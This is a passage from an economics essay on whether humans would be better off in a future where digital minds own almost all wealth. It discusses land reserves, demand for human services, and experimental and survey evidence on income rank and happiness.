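People could ask for the land itself rather than money to bid for it. Shulman and Bostrom defend special protection for humans by pointing out that most people accept the cost of protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as white rhinos. Conservationists set grassland aside for rhinos, which cannot bid for it themselves.

A reserve can consist of fixed allotments or rights that holders may sell. In *Note Biografiche*, a page in memory of Fred Hirsch, his son Donald compares the two for London's road space and for carbon emissions. Tradable rights are more efficient, but poorer people would probably sell theirs because they have more urgent material wants. He doesn't know whether this matters, but suspects that it does for emissions, which countries need to produce essentials.

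The land model can show how much the choice would matter for humans. If they received all the land in addition to 0.01% of everything else, and could rent it out or sell it, the spending habits of the third row would lead them to keep about 11% of it, or 2,000 square metres each. (A landlord who lives almost entirely on rent and spends a tenth of his income on land occupies roughly a tenth of his estate.) The rent from the remaining 89% would raise their income to about twelve times what C provides. If the law forbade them to rent out or sell land, they would keep all of it, but their income would be only what C provides.

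The people who let their land are better off by their own preferences. Desperation is the usual reason for forbidding such sales, but they would not be acting out of desperation if *G* is large enough to make them rich. The remaining worry is about neighbours, because when one family lets its meadow to a data centre, the valley becomes noisier and warmer even for those who refused every offer. A reserve that protects whole regions would deal with this better than one that protects individual plots. Philip Hirsch, another of Fred's sons, gives a working example in South Africa's water law, which sets aside enough water in each river catchment for the ecosystem and for basic human survival instead of allocating all the water by price.

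Setting aside land would not be enough, because heat from machines in the Sahara could warm a protected Europe. Any reserve would also need a limit on total energy use, which makes the planet's capacity to shed heat another good in fixed supply.

How much digital minds would sacrifice by reserving land on Earth for humans depends on when they do it. While industry is confined to the Earth, reserving the whole planet would leave them nowhere to live, and even a partial reserve would be a large sacrifice. Once industry can use the rest of the solar system, the sacrifice is tiny. On Shulman's estimate of the energy available there, policy C's ten-thousandth would be 200,000 times what reaches the Earth. People could keep the entire planet and its sunlight while using only a 200,000th of their energy allowance. Reserving land directly is therefore a good long-run solution to the land problem.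 It is harder early on, when the land is most contested and the two sides have to settle the terms.

Substitutes may also reduce the need for land. Trammell argues that products in fixed supply rarely come to dominate an economy, because high prices encourage people to invent alternatives. Farmers learned to grow more food on less land. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, even though no rival tastes exactly like it. He values the *Mona Lisa* at roughly $900 million, less than *The Da Vinci Code* took in cinemas.

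Substitutes work well for the services that land provides. Food can come from indoor farms, and a space habitat could offer more room than any house on Earth. For many people, a virtual beach might be nearly as good as a real one. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to meet their needs with virtual goods that cost far less than housing and transport, and humans could use some of the same goods. But substitutes work less well when someone wants a particular thing. Philip Hirsch mentions that he can't afford a view of Sydney Harbour. A good enough headset could give him the view, but not a home by the water in the place where he lives and knows people. Similarly, a perfect copy of Jerusalem in orbit would not settle who gets to live in the original city.

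Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, doubts that expanding into space would end the competition. Even if our descendants used 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at nearly the speed of light, that energy would be finite. Minds that copy themselves would fill the region, and crowding would be worst near the starting point. Anyone who wanted an inch of ground there might have to take it from another superintelligence. His argument supports reserving the Earth in particular, since it is the starting point and many people will want to stay.

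The remaining possibility is that digital minds won't want much of what humans prize. This is easy to believe about tastes, and Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give digital minds preferences that are very cheap to satisfy. But their demand for land would have to be very low. In the table, humans keep half of the land only if the fraction that digital minds spend on it is a ten-thousandth of the fraction that humans spend.

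A digital mind with no interest in land would still need it as an input. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, models output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*,

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour by humans or machines, *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. Doubling labour, capital and land doubles output, but nobody can double the land, so further labour and capital become less and less productive. In a competitive market with this formula, landowners receive the fraction *c* of all income no matter how large the economy becomes. If *c* is 5%, digital minds will in effect spend 5% on land even if they never look at it, and humans will get 3.7 square metres each.

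Barnett expects technological progress to delay this squeeze but eventually to reach physical limits. A large enough population of AI workers could then bid up land until food became expensive. He sees about a two-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 100 years, but stresses that people could live well on dividends or welfare payments instead. His formula assumes that the supply of usable land stays fixed, which is much more realistic for an economy confined to the Earth than for one spreading through the solar system. It also assumes that machines can never reduce the need for land enough to lower its share of income, though the history of farming suggests that they might.

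Modest tastes may not last either. Schwitzgebel points out that minds uninterested in reproduction would still compete with the descendants of minds that reproduce. Designing contented digital minds would therefore protect the land only if a rule also prevented greedy ones from being copied, and anyone able to enforce that rule could probably enforce a land reserve.

### What people want from other people

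Human attention is also in fixed supply when the population is constant, because growth does not add hours to anyone's day. Some services are valuable mainly because a human provides them, and in 2026 economists argued about whether these services would keep people in work once machines could do everything else. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, says he thinks they will make up a substantial part of the economy. He calls this part the "relational sector" and includes nurses, teachers, therapists and tailors as well as artists.

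He reasons from the history of farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their growing incomes on other things. He cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Today the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

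Imas also has experimental evidence that people value exclusivity. In a study with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the experimenters would randomly bar some participants from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas later told Patel that exclusivity made no difference to the AI prints, which overstates his published result. The bids suggest that people regard machine products as endlessly reproducible even when only one exists. This is a reason to doubt that virtual or artificial substitutes could replace treasured originals, though bids for prints are weak evidence about what people would want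 in a vastly richer world.

Trammell shows how strong the case for human services could be before explaining why he rejects it. Let *K* be the machine-made goods and *L* the human services that a person consumes, and let her well-being be

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Machines can give her up to 10 units of well-being and humans at most 1, so she doesn't depend on human services. But she soon gets nearly all the well-being that machines can give. If she has 10 units of machine-made goods (*K*) and 1 unit of human services (*L*), another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to her. In a market where prices match what an extra unit of each is worth to her, 99% of spending goes to human services.

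He thinks that new products will prevent this. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Time is another obstacle, because people at a concert give up the chance to do something else. If machine entertainment becomes good enough, they may decline even a free concert.

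Imas answers that he is making a narrower claim, that labour's share of all income may fall while human services remain a large sector in rich countries. In the comments under the essay, Trammell replied that the rich have spent more on human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet society, though hundreds of times richer now, still spends almost nothing on human performers. Performers are a narrow test, as Imas insists, and the categories he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those people have their jobs because no machine can do the work yet, so their number doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a human. Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to settle this.

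The case for C does not depend on who is right about labour's share. Humans under C need to be able to afford each other's services, and they are in a better position to do that than to afford land. Patel observed that only humans have this preference for human services. If that stays true, humans will bid only against one another, and digital wealth will not directly raise the price. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer, a music lesson will cost a hundred times as much, and people will on average get as many lessons as now. Lessons would be no harder to get even if the human sector shrank to a millionth of the world economy.

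Digital minds could indirectly raise the price of human services by driving up rents. A music teacher's fees, for example, must cover her rent. Inequality among humans also matters, because a few very rich families could hire the best teachers and nurses for themselves.

The larger change would come if digital minds wanted human services too. Imas said he saw no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans, but even a faint preference would matter because digital minds would have so much more to spend. Suppose humans own assets that yield 0.01% of the world's income, spend a fifth of their total income on one another's services, and work the same hours whatever the pay. If digital minds then spent a further 0.01% of the world's income on human services, wages would rise sixfold and digital minds would buy two thirds of the hours worked.

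This differs from being outbid for land that someone else owns, because the money goes to humans. In the example, their total income doubles, and those who work gain the most. But a retired woman who lives on her savings and wants a human nurse would pay six times as much per hour from an unchanged income.

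## Experiments on trading income for rank

People may dislike having less than others even when others' wealth doesn't make land or nursing more expensive for them. To test this, economists ask people to choose between imaginary worlds where prices are the same but incomes differ.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey of this kind in 1998, with respondents at an American university. They asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 a year where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 a year where others earn $200,000. The second option doubles what a respondent can buy but leaves her with half as much as others. According to *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001), 48% preferred the lower income with the higher rank. Only 20% preferred one week of vacation where others had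 none to two weeks where others had four. Rank mattered most for respondents' own attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor.

The two economists compared more kinds of goods in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005). In passages quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, they report that people cared more about rank in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work. Health and safety were among the areas where rank mattered least. Researchers who repeated the survey in France got mostly similar results. The finding on health favours policy C, because better medicine is one of the main things great wealth could buy, and someone cured of cancer would probably not mind much that digital minds never get it.

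### How much income people give up for rank

Repeated choices can show how much income someone would give up to live in the society she prefers, while a single choice shows only which society that is. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) repeatedly asked Swedish students to choose the society in which an imaginary grandchild would be most content. They found a strong concern for relative income. They asked about a grandchild so that the students would not think about their own circumstances.

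Alpizar and colleagues used the same method with 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. They told the students that prices were the same in every society, and that they should choose what was best for the grandchild, even if another society was better overall. Their main formula for the grandchild's well-being is

*v* = *x* / *m*^γ,

where *x* is the grandchild's income, *m* is the average income in the society and γ is the degree of positionality. This is the fraction of the benefit from a small raise that comes from having more relative to others. If γ is 0, only the grandchild's own income matters. If γ is 1, only its ratio to the average matters.

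In society A, the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month, about $1,000 at the time, and the average was 360,000. The students compared A with seven versions of society B, where the average was 240,000 and the grandchild's income fell from one question to the next. In the fourth question it was 245,000. A student is indifferent between the two societies if

300 / 360^γ = 245 / 240^γ.

This gives 1.5^γ = 300/245, or about 1.22, so γ is 0.5. A student who chooses B gives up 55,000 colones a month to put the grandchild just above the average, so her γ is above 0.5. If she chooses A, it is lower.

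Alpizar and colleagues found an average γ of 0.45 after excluding the 13.5% of students whose answers were inconsistent. On the same scale, anyone who chose the $50,000 in the American survey has a γ above one third. Between 42% and 52% of the Costa Rican students were above that level, which agrees well with the 48% in the American survey.

The students also made choices about particular goods. The average γ was about 0.55 for cars and housing and 0.41 for vacation and insurance. The figure for insurance is surprisingly high, since few people know how well their neighbours are insured. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that the survey may have raised it by showing respondents what everybody else has.

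Like Frank, they would tax spending that lowers other people's relative position, and they calculate the rate from these figures. With vacation as the untaxed good, the tax on cars is (0.55 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.55), or about 31% of the price. If humans did compare themselves with digital minds, the same reasoning would support taxing whatever digital minds consume that makes humans feel poorer.

But few students were close to the average of 0.45. For 44% of students γ was below 0.125, and for 31% it was 1 or more. To be in the high group, a student had to choose B even when the grandchild earned 200,000 there. That version of B is society A with every income cut by a third, so the grandchild is poorer but just as far below the average in percentage terms. Some students may have cared about the gap in colones, which shrinks from 60,000 to 40,000. Others probably followed a simple rule of always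 choosing B. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that people might do this to save effort, or because they like to think of themselves as caring about status.

A rule may also explain why 22% turned down a higher rank for the grandchild even when it cost nothing. The study is good evidence that people care about both absolute and relative income, but 0.45 describes the typical person poorly. It is also unclear who cares most about relative standing. Women were more positional than men in Costa Rica, but Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of gender in their 2005 survey.

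### Paying to make others poorer

People choosing a society for an imaginary grandchild might choose differently if their own money were at stake. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran an experiment with real cash. At Warwick University, 116 people played in groups of four and won money by betting. Two players in each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. They had about £11 on average after the betting, and the other two had about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money. Burning a pound cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could gain money by doing it.

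Even so, 62.5% of the players burned some of the others' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of her earnings. At the highest price, players spent about 15% of their own earnings on burning, and a higher price did not reduce the number who burned money. Richer players lost the most. The disadvantaged players were especially keen to burn money that others had received as a gift, so they seem to have cared about fairness as well as rank.

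Some players also burned money pre-emptively. All players could burn at the same time, and one advantaged player explained afterwards that he had burned the others' money because he expected them to burn his. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* describes a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect. Almost half of the players chose to burn, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

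Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, removed the fear of retaliation by allowing only one player in each pair to burn, and studied the pairs in which that player was the poorer one. Here 64 of 184 people, about one in three, burned anything. At the largest gap, eight to one, a player with €4 could pay €1 to destroy €29 of the other player's €32, leaving both with €3. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that much of the burning at Warwick was defensive.

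Celse also tested whether people are more tolerant of wealth that others have earned. In one condition a computer assigned the money at random, and in the other it depended on how often each player could click a mouse in a minute. About the same proportion of players burned money in both conditions. But those who did burned almost twice as much when the money depended on clicking, an average of 6.4 out of a possible 10 units, compared with 3.3. Celse's explanation is that losing hurts more after making an effort.

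This is hard to reconcile with the Warwick players' dislike of unearned gifts. Digital minds could provoke both reactions, with some people resenting them for inheriting an economy that humans built and others resenting being outworked by them.

Burning other players' money is weaker evidence of a desire for rank than it first appears. In Celse's experiment, players could at most make the two payoffs equal, so nobody was paying to come out ahead, and most left the richer person's money alone. The amounts were also small. Zizzo and Oswald doubt that higher stakes would change the pattern much, since people behave similarly with small and large sums in related bargaining games. But a few pounds won in a laboratory are very different from the income someone lives on.

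### Applying the estimates to policy C

In the Costa Rican income questions, the grandchild's income was never more than 25% above the average or 17% below it. Under policy C, digital minds together own about 10,000 times as much as humans together. Applying the formula to such a large gap extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows which assumptions matter.

If the average human's income and the average income of those she compares herself with both equal 1 today, her income under C becomes *G*/10,000. She is better off than today if this is more than *m*^γ. If humans compare themselves only with one another, *m* is also *G*/10,000, so for any γ below 1 she is better off once *G* passes 10,000, the same break-even point as when rank doesn't matter.

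If humans compare themselves with the average digital mind, the result depends on how many digital minds there are. The average digital mind has 10,000 times as much as a human if there is one digital mind per human, but the same amount if there are 10,000 per human.

Alpizar and colleagues also fitted a second formula, *v* = *x* − δ*m*, in which people care about the gap in money instead of the ratio. The average δ was 0.40. The table gives the growth factor at which humans become better off than today according to each formula, using the average estimates.

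| Humans compare themselves with | *G* needed if the ratio matters | *G* needed if the money gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| One another | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Digital minds, 10,000 per human | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Digital minds, 1,000 per human | About 66,000 | No amount is enough |
| Digital minds, one per human | About 19 million | No amount is enough |

With the ratio formula, enough growth always makes up for low rank as long as γ is below 1, because doubling everyone's income makes everyone better off. With the other formula, growth can leave people worse off, because the gap in money grows with the economy. The two formulas give nearly the same predictions for the Costa Rican choices. An earlier test by Johansson-Stenman and colleagues slightly supports the ratio formula, but they wanted more research before concluding anything. The experiments therefore can't show whether growth would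 compensate humans who compared themselves with much richer digital minds.

The outcome also depends on a person's γ. With one digital mind per human and the ratio formula, someone with a γ of 0.125 is better off than today once *G* reaches about 37,000. If γ is 0.56, the estimate for housing, *G* has to exceed a billion. If γ is 1 or more, no amount of growth is enough. If the most positional students meant what they answered, nearly a third of people would have a γ that high, and it would be wrong to say that almost everyone gains. This would be a serious problem for C, but only if people compare themselves with digital minds.

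There is some reason to think they mostly wouldn't. A University of Vermont report on a later survey by Solnick describes Americans as wanting to be "just ahead of the Joneses", or slightly better off than their neighbours. C doesn't change the standing of human neighbours relative to one another.

### Losing to a machine

People sometimes judge themselves against machines. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran eleven experiments with 6,801 people. They showed participants the same jokes, stories, poems and pictures, but told some that AI had made the work and others that a person had. People who thought the work came from AI felt more confident about their own creative ability. Reich and Teeny conclude that people compare themselves with AI and regard it as a weak rival in creative work. The effect was smaller for factual tasks, where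 people think AI is at least as good as they are.

This shows that even a comparison with a machine can affect people. But the boost in confidence depends on people having a low opinion of AI's creativity, and that opinion could change quickly. If people came to see AI as the better artist, the same comparison might make them less confident. Confidence in one's ability is also only a small part of well-being.

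People's reactions to losing to a machine differ between studies. The Cornell Daily Sun's *When It's Humans Versus Robots, People Don't Like to Lose* (2019) describes an experiment at Cornell University in which people competed against a robot and lost confidence when it did better. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* describes how people trusted an AI system much less after it beat them at poker, and rated it as less competent. HIIG attributes this to envy and threatened self-esteem.

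Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* reports that people who heard partway through an IQ test that a machine was beating them got no more answers right afterwards, but reached the right answers faster. Earlier studies had found that losing to other people made performance worse. The researchers suggest that losing to a machine may matter less for someone's "social self-image". This is plausible, but comparing separate studies is a weak way to test it. A better test would give two groups the same defeat and tell one group that a person had won and the other that a machine had.

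Losing at poker is also different from owning less. No one in these experiments chose between more money in a world where machines are far richer and less money in a world where they are not. Researchers could adapt the grandchild method to offer that choice. In one society, the grandchild and every other human would receive $100,000 a year and each digital mind $1 billion. In the other, every human and every digital mind would receive $80,000. Anyone who chose the second society would be giving up a fifth of the grandchild's income to keep machines from outranking the grandchild. But respondents would have to guess how it feels to live among digital minds, and people who had grown up with them as colleagues and friends might answer differently.

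## Population data on income, rank and well-being

Researchers have asked millions of people how happy they are, at different incomes and among neighbours and colleagues who earn more or less than they do. The answers help to test whether a higher income keeps making people better off, and whether a rise in other people's incomes takes away some of that gain. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has lived among digital minds that own nearly everything.

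### Whether growth makes whole countries happier

The economist Richard Easterlin opened this debate in 1974. *The Easterlin Paradox*, a later restatement by Easterlin and O'Connor, describes two patterns that seem to conflict. At any one time, richer people and richer countries are happier than poorer ones, but over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster do not gain happiness faster. Easterlin and O'Connor attribute this mainly to social comparison. People enjoy earning more than those around them, and they don't gain that advantage when everyone's income rises together.

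A simple formula shows what this would mean for policy C:

*u* = ln(own income) − *k* × ln(reference income).

Here *u* is well-being and the reference income is what people in the reference group typically have. The equation is the logarithm of the formula Alpizar and colleagues used for the Costa Rican grandchild, so *k* is their γ, the share of a raise's benefit that comes from having more relative to others. If everyone's income doubles, each person's well-being rises by (1 − *k*) × ln 2. Easterlin's finding that long-run growth adds nothing to well-being therefore implies a *k* close to 1.

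With a *k* of 1, humans under C would be no happier than today however large the economy became, even if they never thought about digital minds. The same would be true under policy A, because all humans would get rich together there too. C would therefore be as good for humans as A.

Comparison explains the first of Easterlin's patterns only in part. If Danes compare themselves with other Danes, comparison can explain why a rich Dane would be happier than a poor one, but not why Denmark would be happier than Bolivia. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers made this point in 2008 with data from many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income by a similar amount within and between countries, and that economic growth is associated with rising happiness. They found no income above which the gains stop, and concluded that relative income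 plays only a limited role, which implies a small *k*.

Easterlin answered in *Paradox Lost?* that his critics mistake recoveries for long-run growth. When a country comes out of a slump, people find jobs again, so output and happiness rise together for a few years. Mixing data from these short upswings with decades of data from other countries makes growth look better for happiness than it is.

The United States is the hardest case for the view that economic growth makes people happier. Its income per person nearly doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-2000s, while average reported happiness hardly moved. Americans may have become happier but changed how they use the scale. A woman who rated her life 7 out of 10 in 1955 and a granddaughter who gives the same rating today may have very different ideas of what a 10 would be.

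Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, try to correct for changes in how people use the rating scale by combining Americans' ratings of their lives at the time with their later ratings of the past. If people once rated their lives at 7 and later remember those years as a 6, the scale has probably stretched. After the correction, American well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with output, health and education. The correction depends on accurate memories, though, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

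*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, a working paper on the same question, proposes a test that does not rely on memory. It tracks how the effect of five major life events on reported happiness changes over the years. If losing a job once lowered people's ratings by a full point and now lowers them by less, each point on the scale may represent a larger change in happiness than before, although people might also mind unemployment less. If rescaling explains even part of the flat trend, *k* is below 1 and equal growth does help, but the long-run data cannot show how far below 1 it is.

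### How far up the income scale the gains go

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness in the United States stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to report how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

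The two sides then examined the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) report finding both patterns. Among the least happy 15% at each income, happiness rises up to about $100,000 and then levels off, with the slope falling from 1.90 to a statistically insignificant 0.34. In the middle of the distribution, happiness keeps rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton had missed the continued rise because most people with good incomes scored near the top on their questions about yesterday's mood, so the questions could only separate the unhappy from everyone else.

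The effect is small in any case. Median happiness is only about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, or roughly four points for every tenfold increase in income. If that trend continued, a hundredfold increase would add about eight points. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* lists two analyses of the American Time Use Survey and one of a German household panel in which income had no relationship with daily happiness.

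The differences in happiness look larger at the very top. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a range of incomes with two wealthy groups, one of 2,129 people and one of 49. The wealthy were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap in happiness between the wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, the two wealthy groups were millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400, the list of the richest Americans. They rated their life satisfaction close to 6 on a seven-point scale, while low-income people rated theirs just above 4.

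These comparisons do not prove that the money made anyone happier, since cheerful people may also be better at getting rich. Lotteries give better evidence. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedish lottery players who won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. How people get their money may also matter. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues found that millionaires who had earned their fortunes were moderately happier than equally rich ones who had inherited them, and humans under C would mostly be in the heirs' position.

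This evidence supports the view that C would improve on today, but it counts against Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that C is 90% as good as A. The estimate depends on happiness levelling off early as income rises, and average happiness shows no sign of that. If happiness rises by four points out of 100 for every tenfold increase in income, humans would always be about 16 points happier under A than under C.

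The meaning of the line is in some doubt, however. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) points out that a survey answer involves two steps, from income to happiness and from happiness to the number a person reports, and either can bend the curve. If people hesitate to use the top of the scale, happiness could be rising faster than their answers suggest. Other reporting habits could make it seem to rise faster than it does. The paper uses response times as a check. Someone who is clearly happy answers quickly, while someone near the borderline hesitates, so response times give information about strength of feeling that the answers leave out. This works only if strong feelings speed up answers equally in the groups compared.

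A more basic limitation is that nobody has data on a society a hundred times richer than today's rich countries. Incomes in the richest countries are about a hundred times those in the poorest, but that whole range lies below the level in question. American income per person has risen only about fourfold since 1950, when national happiness surveys were still new. The large surveys also include few people with high incomes. Donnelly and colleagues note that the surveys' top income categories often begin between $110,000 and $150,000.

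The 49 people from the Forbes 400 were more than a hundred times richer than the average American, but they were also at the top of the ranking. They had servants because other people needed the wages. If everyone had been as rich as they were, they would have had neither the rank nor the servants. Their money could also buy only what existed at the time. Killingsworth and colleagues suspect that some miseries persist at high incomes, including clinical depression, which wealth does little to relieve while good treatments are lacking. An economy a million times larger might well develop a cure, in which case the happiness of today's rich would be a poor guide to how much people would gain.

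### Whether other people's income hurts

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) is the best-known study of how neighbours' earnings affect people. Luttmer used interviews with about 10,000 Americans in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched them with earnings in their local areas, each with at least 100,000 people. Because well-paid people may choose to live near each other, he used predicted local earnings instead of actual ones, based on each area's mix of industries and occupations and on national pay in those jobs. When machinists' pay rises nationwide, for instance, the prediction rises most where many machinists live.

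Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income, which puts *k* near 1. The effect was stronger among people who often spent time with their neighbours, but not among those who often saw friends from elsewhere. This pattern would be expected if people compare themselves with their neighbours. High local prices can't easily explain it, because they affect sociable and unsociable people alike.

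*Income and Well-Being* reports a similar result from a survey that compared individual income with average income in each county. People with higher incomes were happier, more satisfied and less troubled by negative emotions. People in richer counties were also less troubled by negative emotions, but they were no happier or more satisfied. The proposed explanation is that money prevents hunger and cold, which hurt no matter what other people have, while happiness depends on having more than others. If so, further growth would do little for people who are already warm and well fed. But counties differ in much besides income, and crowding or long working hours in rich counties could also reduce happiness.

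An experiment by David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez (2012) avoids such problems. They emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about a newspaper website that listed the pay of every public employee in the state. A few days later they surveyed both these people and staff who had not received the email, and about 6,400 replied. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and with the job, and more of them said they intended to look for a new job. It did not make those paid more than the median any more satisfied. Learning about others' pay therefore made staff less satisfied on the whole, although nobody's salary had changed.

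Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers put them online, where anyone could easily look up a neighbour's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare rich and poor Norwegians before and after the change. The happiness gap between them widened by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. More than a fifth of the happiness gap after 2001 (29/129) therefore came from people knowing each other's incomes rather than from what those incomes could buy. Rank may contribute more than this, since Norwegians could already guess a good deal about incomes from houses and cars. Being seen to be poor may also hurt because others treat a person worse, which is a different harm from envy.

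In these studies, people did not benefit from their neighbours' money. Cash transfers in Kenya show what can happen when they do. The charity GiveDirectly gave randomly chosen poor households about $400 or $1,500, adjusted for local prices. Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro found that life satisfaction fell among people whose neighbours had received money, most of all among those who had received nothing themselves. This fall was larger than the rise from receiving money oneself, but it faded with time. They found no clear harm on other measures, such as depression and stress.

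A much larger Kenyan experiment gave a different result. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied transfers of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households, in a trial covering 653 villages. Recipients spent much of the money locally, which raised the earnings of shopkeepers and labourers in households that had received nothing, and those households also consumed more. Egger and colleagues found no significant harm to their well-being.

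The two results are compatible if neighbours' wealth both harms and helps people, and the benefit was greater in the second case. Which result is closer to C depends on how much of the digital minds' spending reaches humans. If digital minds buy human services or give away medical research, they resemble the customers in the second experiment. If they trade almost entirely with each other, humans see them get rich but gain little from it.

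### Why inequality seems to do so little harm

*No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (Nicolas Sommet and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) found that, on average, people in more unequal areas were no less satisfied and had no worse mental health. It is the largest test so far of whether unequal places are unhappier, as one might expect if richer neighbours make people unhappy. It pooled 168 studies. The combined sample was 11,389,871 people in 38,335 geographical areas, according to the part of the abstract reprinted in Free Market Alternative's *Individuals in more unequal areas do not report lower subjective well-being* (2025).

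According to the rest of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, Sommet and colleagues rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias, although they were more certain of the null results than of the negative ones. Inequality was nonetheless associated with worse mental health in low-income samples, with lower well-being where inflation was high, and with higher well-being where inflation was low. They found the same exceptions in separate Gallup World Poll data on up to two million people. The title of Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the findings, because most of these studies test only for a correlation, and a harm in some places can cancel a benefit in others.

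This null result counts less against Luttmer's finding than it appears to, because inequality is the spread of incomes around the average, while Luttmer measured what happens when the average goes up. In one town everyone earns $50,000. In another, half the people earn $30,000 and half earn $70,000. The average is the same, so a teacher on $50,000 would have the same reference income in both towns, and the formula would give her the same well-being whatever her *k*. People could therefore care a great deal about their neighbours' income and still show no response to inequality.

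People may also be unaware of how unequal their area is. *Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that well-being is more closely related to perceived inequality than to actual inequality. People who perceived more inequality also reported a wider gap between their actual and ideal happiness. This fits the Norwegian case, where people learned about one another's incomes when the records went online, though the incomes themselves had not changed. The direction of influence remains unclear, because unhappy people may be quicker to notice unfairness.

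The meta-analysis is somewhat reassuring about inequality between rich and poor humans under policy C, but it has little relevance to the gap between humans and digital minds. That gap would arise mostly because others became wealthier, which is the situation Luttmer studied, and it would be far wider than any gap between neighbours in the 168 studies.

### A hundredfold gain in different company

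Suppose that the economy has grown a millionfold, so that humans under C are on average 100 times richer than today. With today's own income and reference income both set to 1, a person's well-being changes from 0 to

ln 100 − *k* × ln(reference income).

If people compare themselves with other humans who have gained just as much, the reference income also rises 100-fold and the change is (1 − *k*) × ln 100, which is a gain for any *k* below 1. If the reference income rises 10,000-fold because it includes digital minds, the change is ln 100 − *k* × ln 10,000. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, that equals (1 − 2*k*) × ln 100, which is a loss if *k* is above 0.5.

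The table expresses each result as the raise or pay cut that would have the same effect today if nobody else's income changed.

| *k* | Reference rises 100-fold (other humans) | Reference rises 10,000-fold (richer digital minds) | Reference stays at today's level (very many digital minds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 times the income | 16 times | 100 times |
| 0.45 | 13 times | 1.6 times | 100 times |
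| 0.8 | 2.5 times | 0.06 times | 100 times |
| 1 | No change | 0.01 times | 100 times |

At the Costa Rican average of 0.45, a hundredfold increase in income feels like a raise of about 60% to someone who compares herself with the richer digital minds. At 0.8, it feels like losing 94% of her income. Luttmer's estimate is near the last row.

The final column assumes a million digital minds for each human. Each digital mind then has about as much as a human has today, and humans are 100 times richer than the digital minds. More digital minds would widen that gap. But money may be the wrong measure, because on Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a digital mind gets 120 times as much life as a human from the same energy. A digital mind with a hundredth of a human's income might therefore live at least as well as the human, and humans would probably notice.

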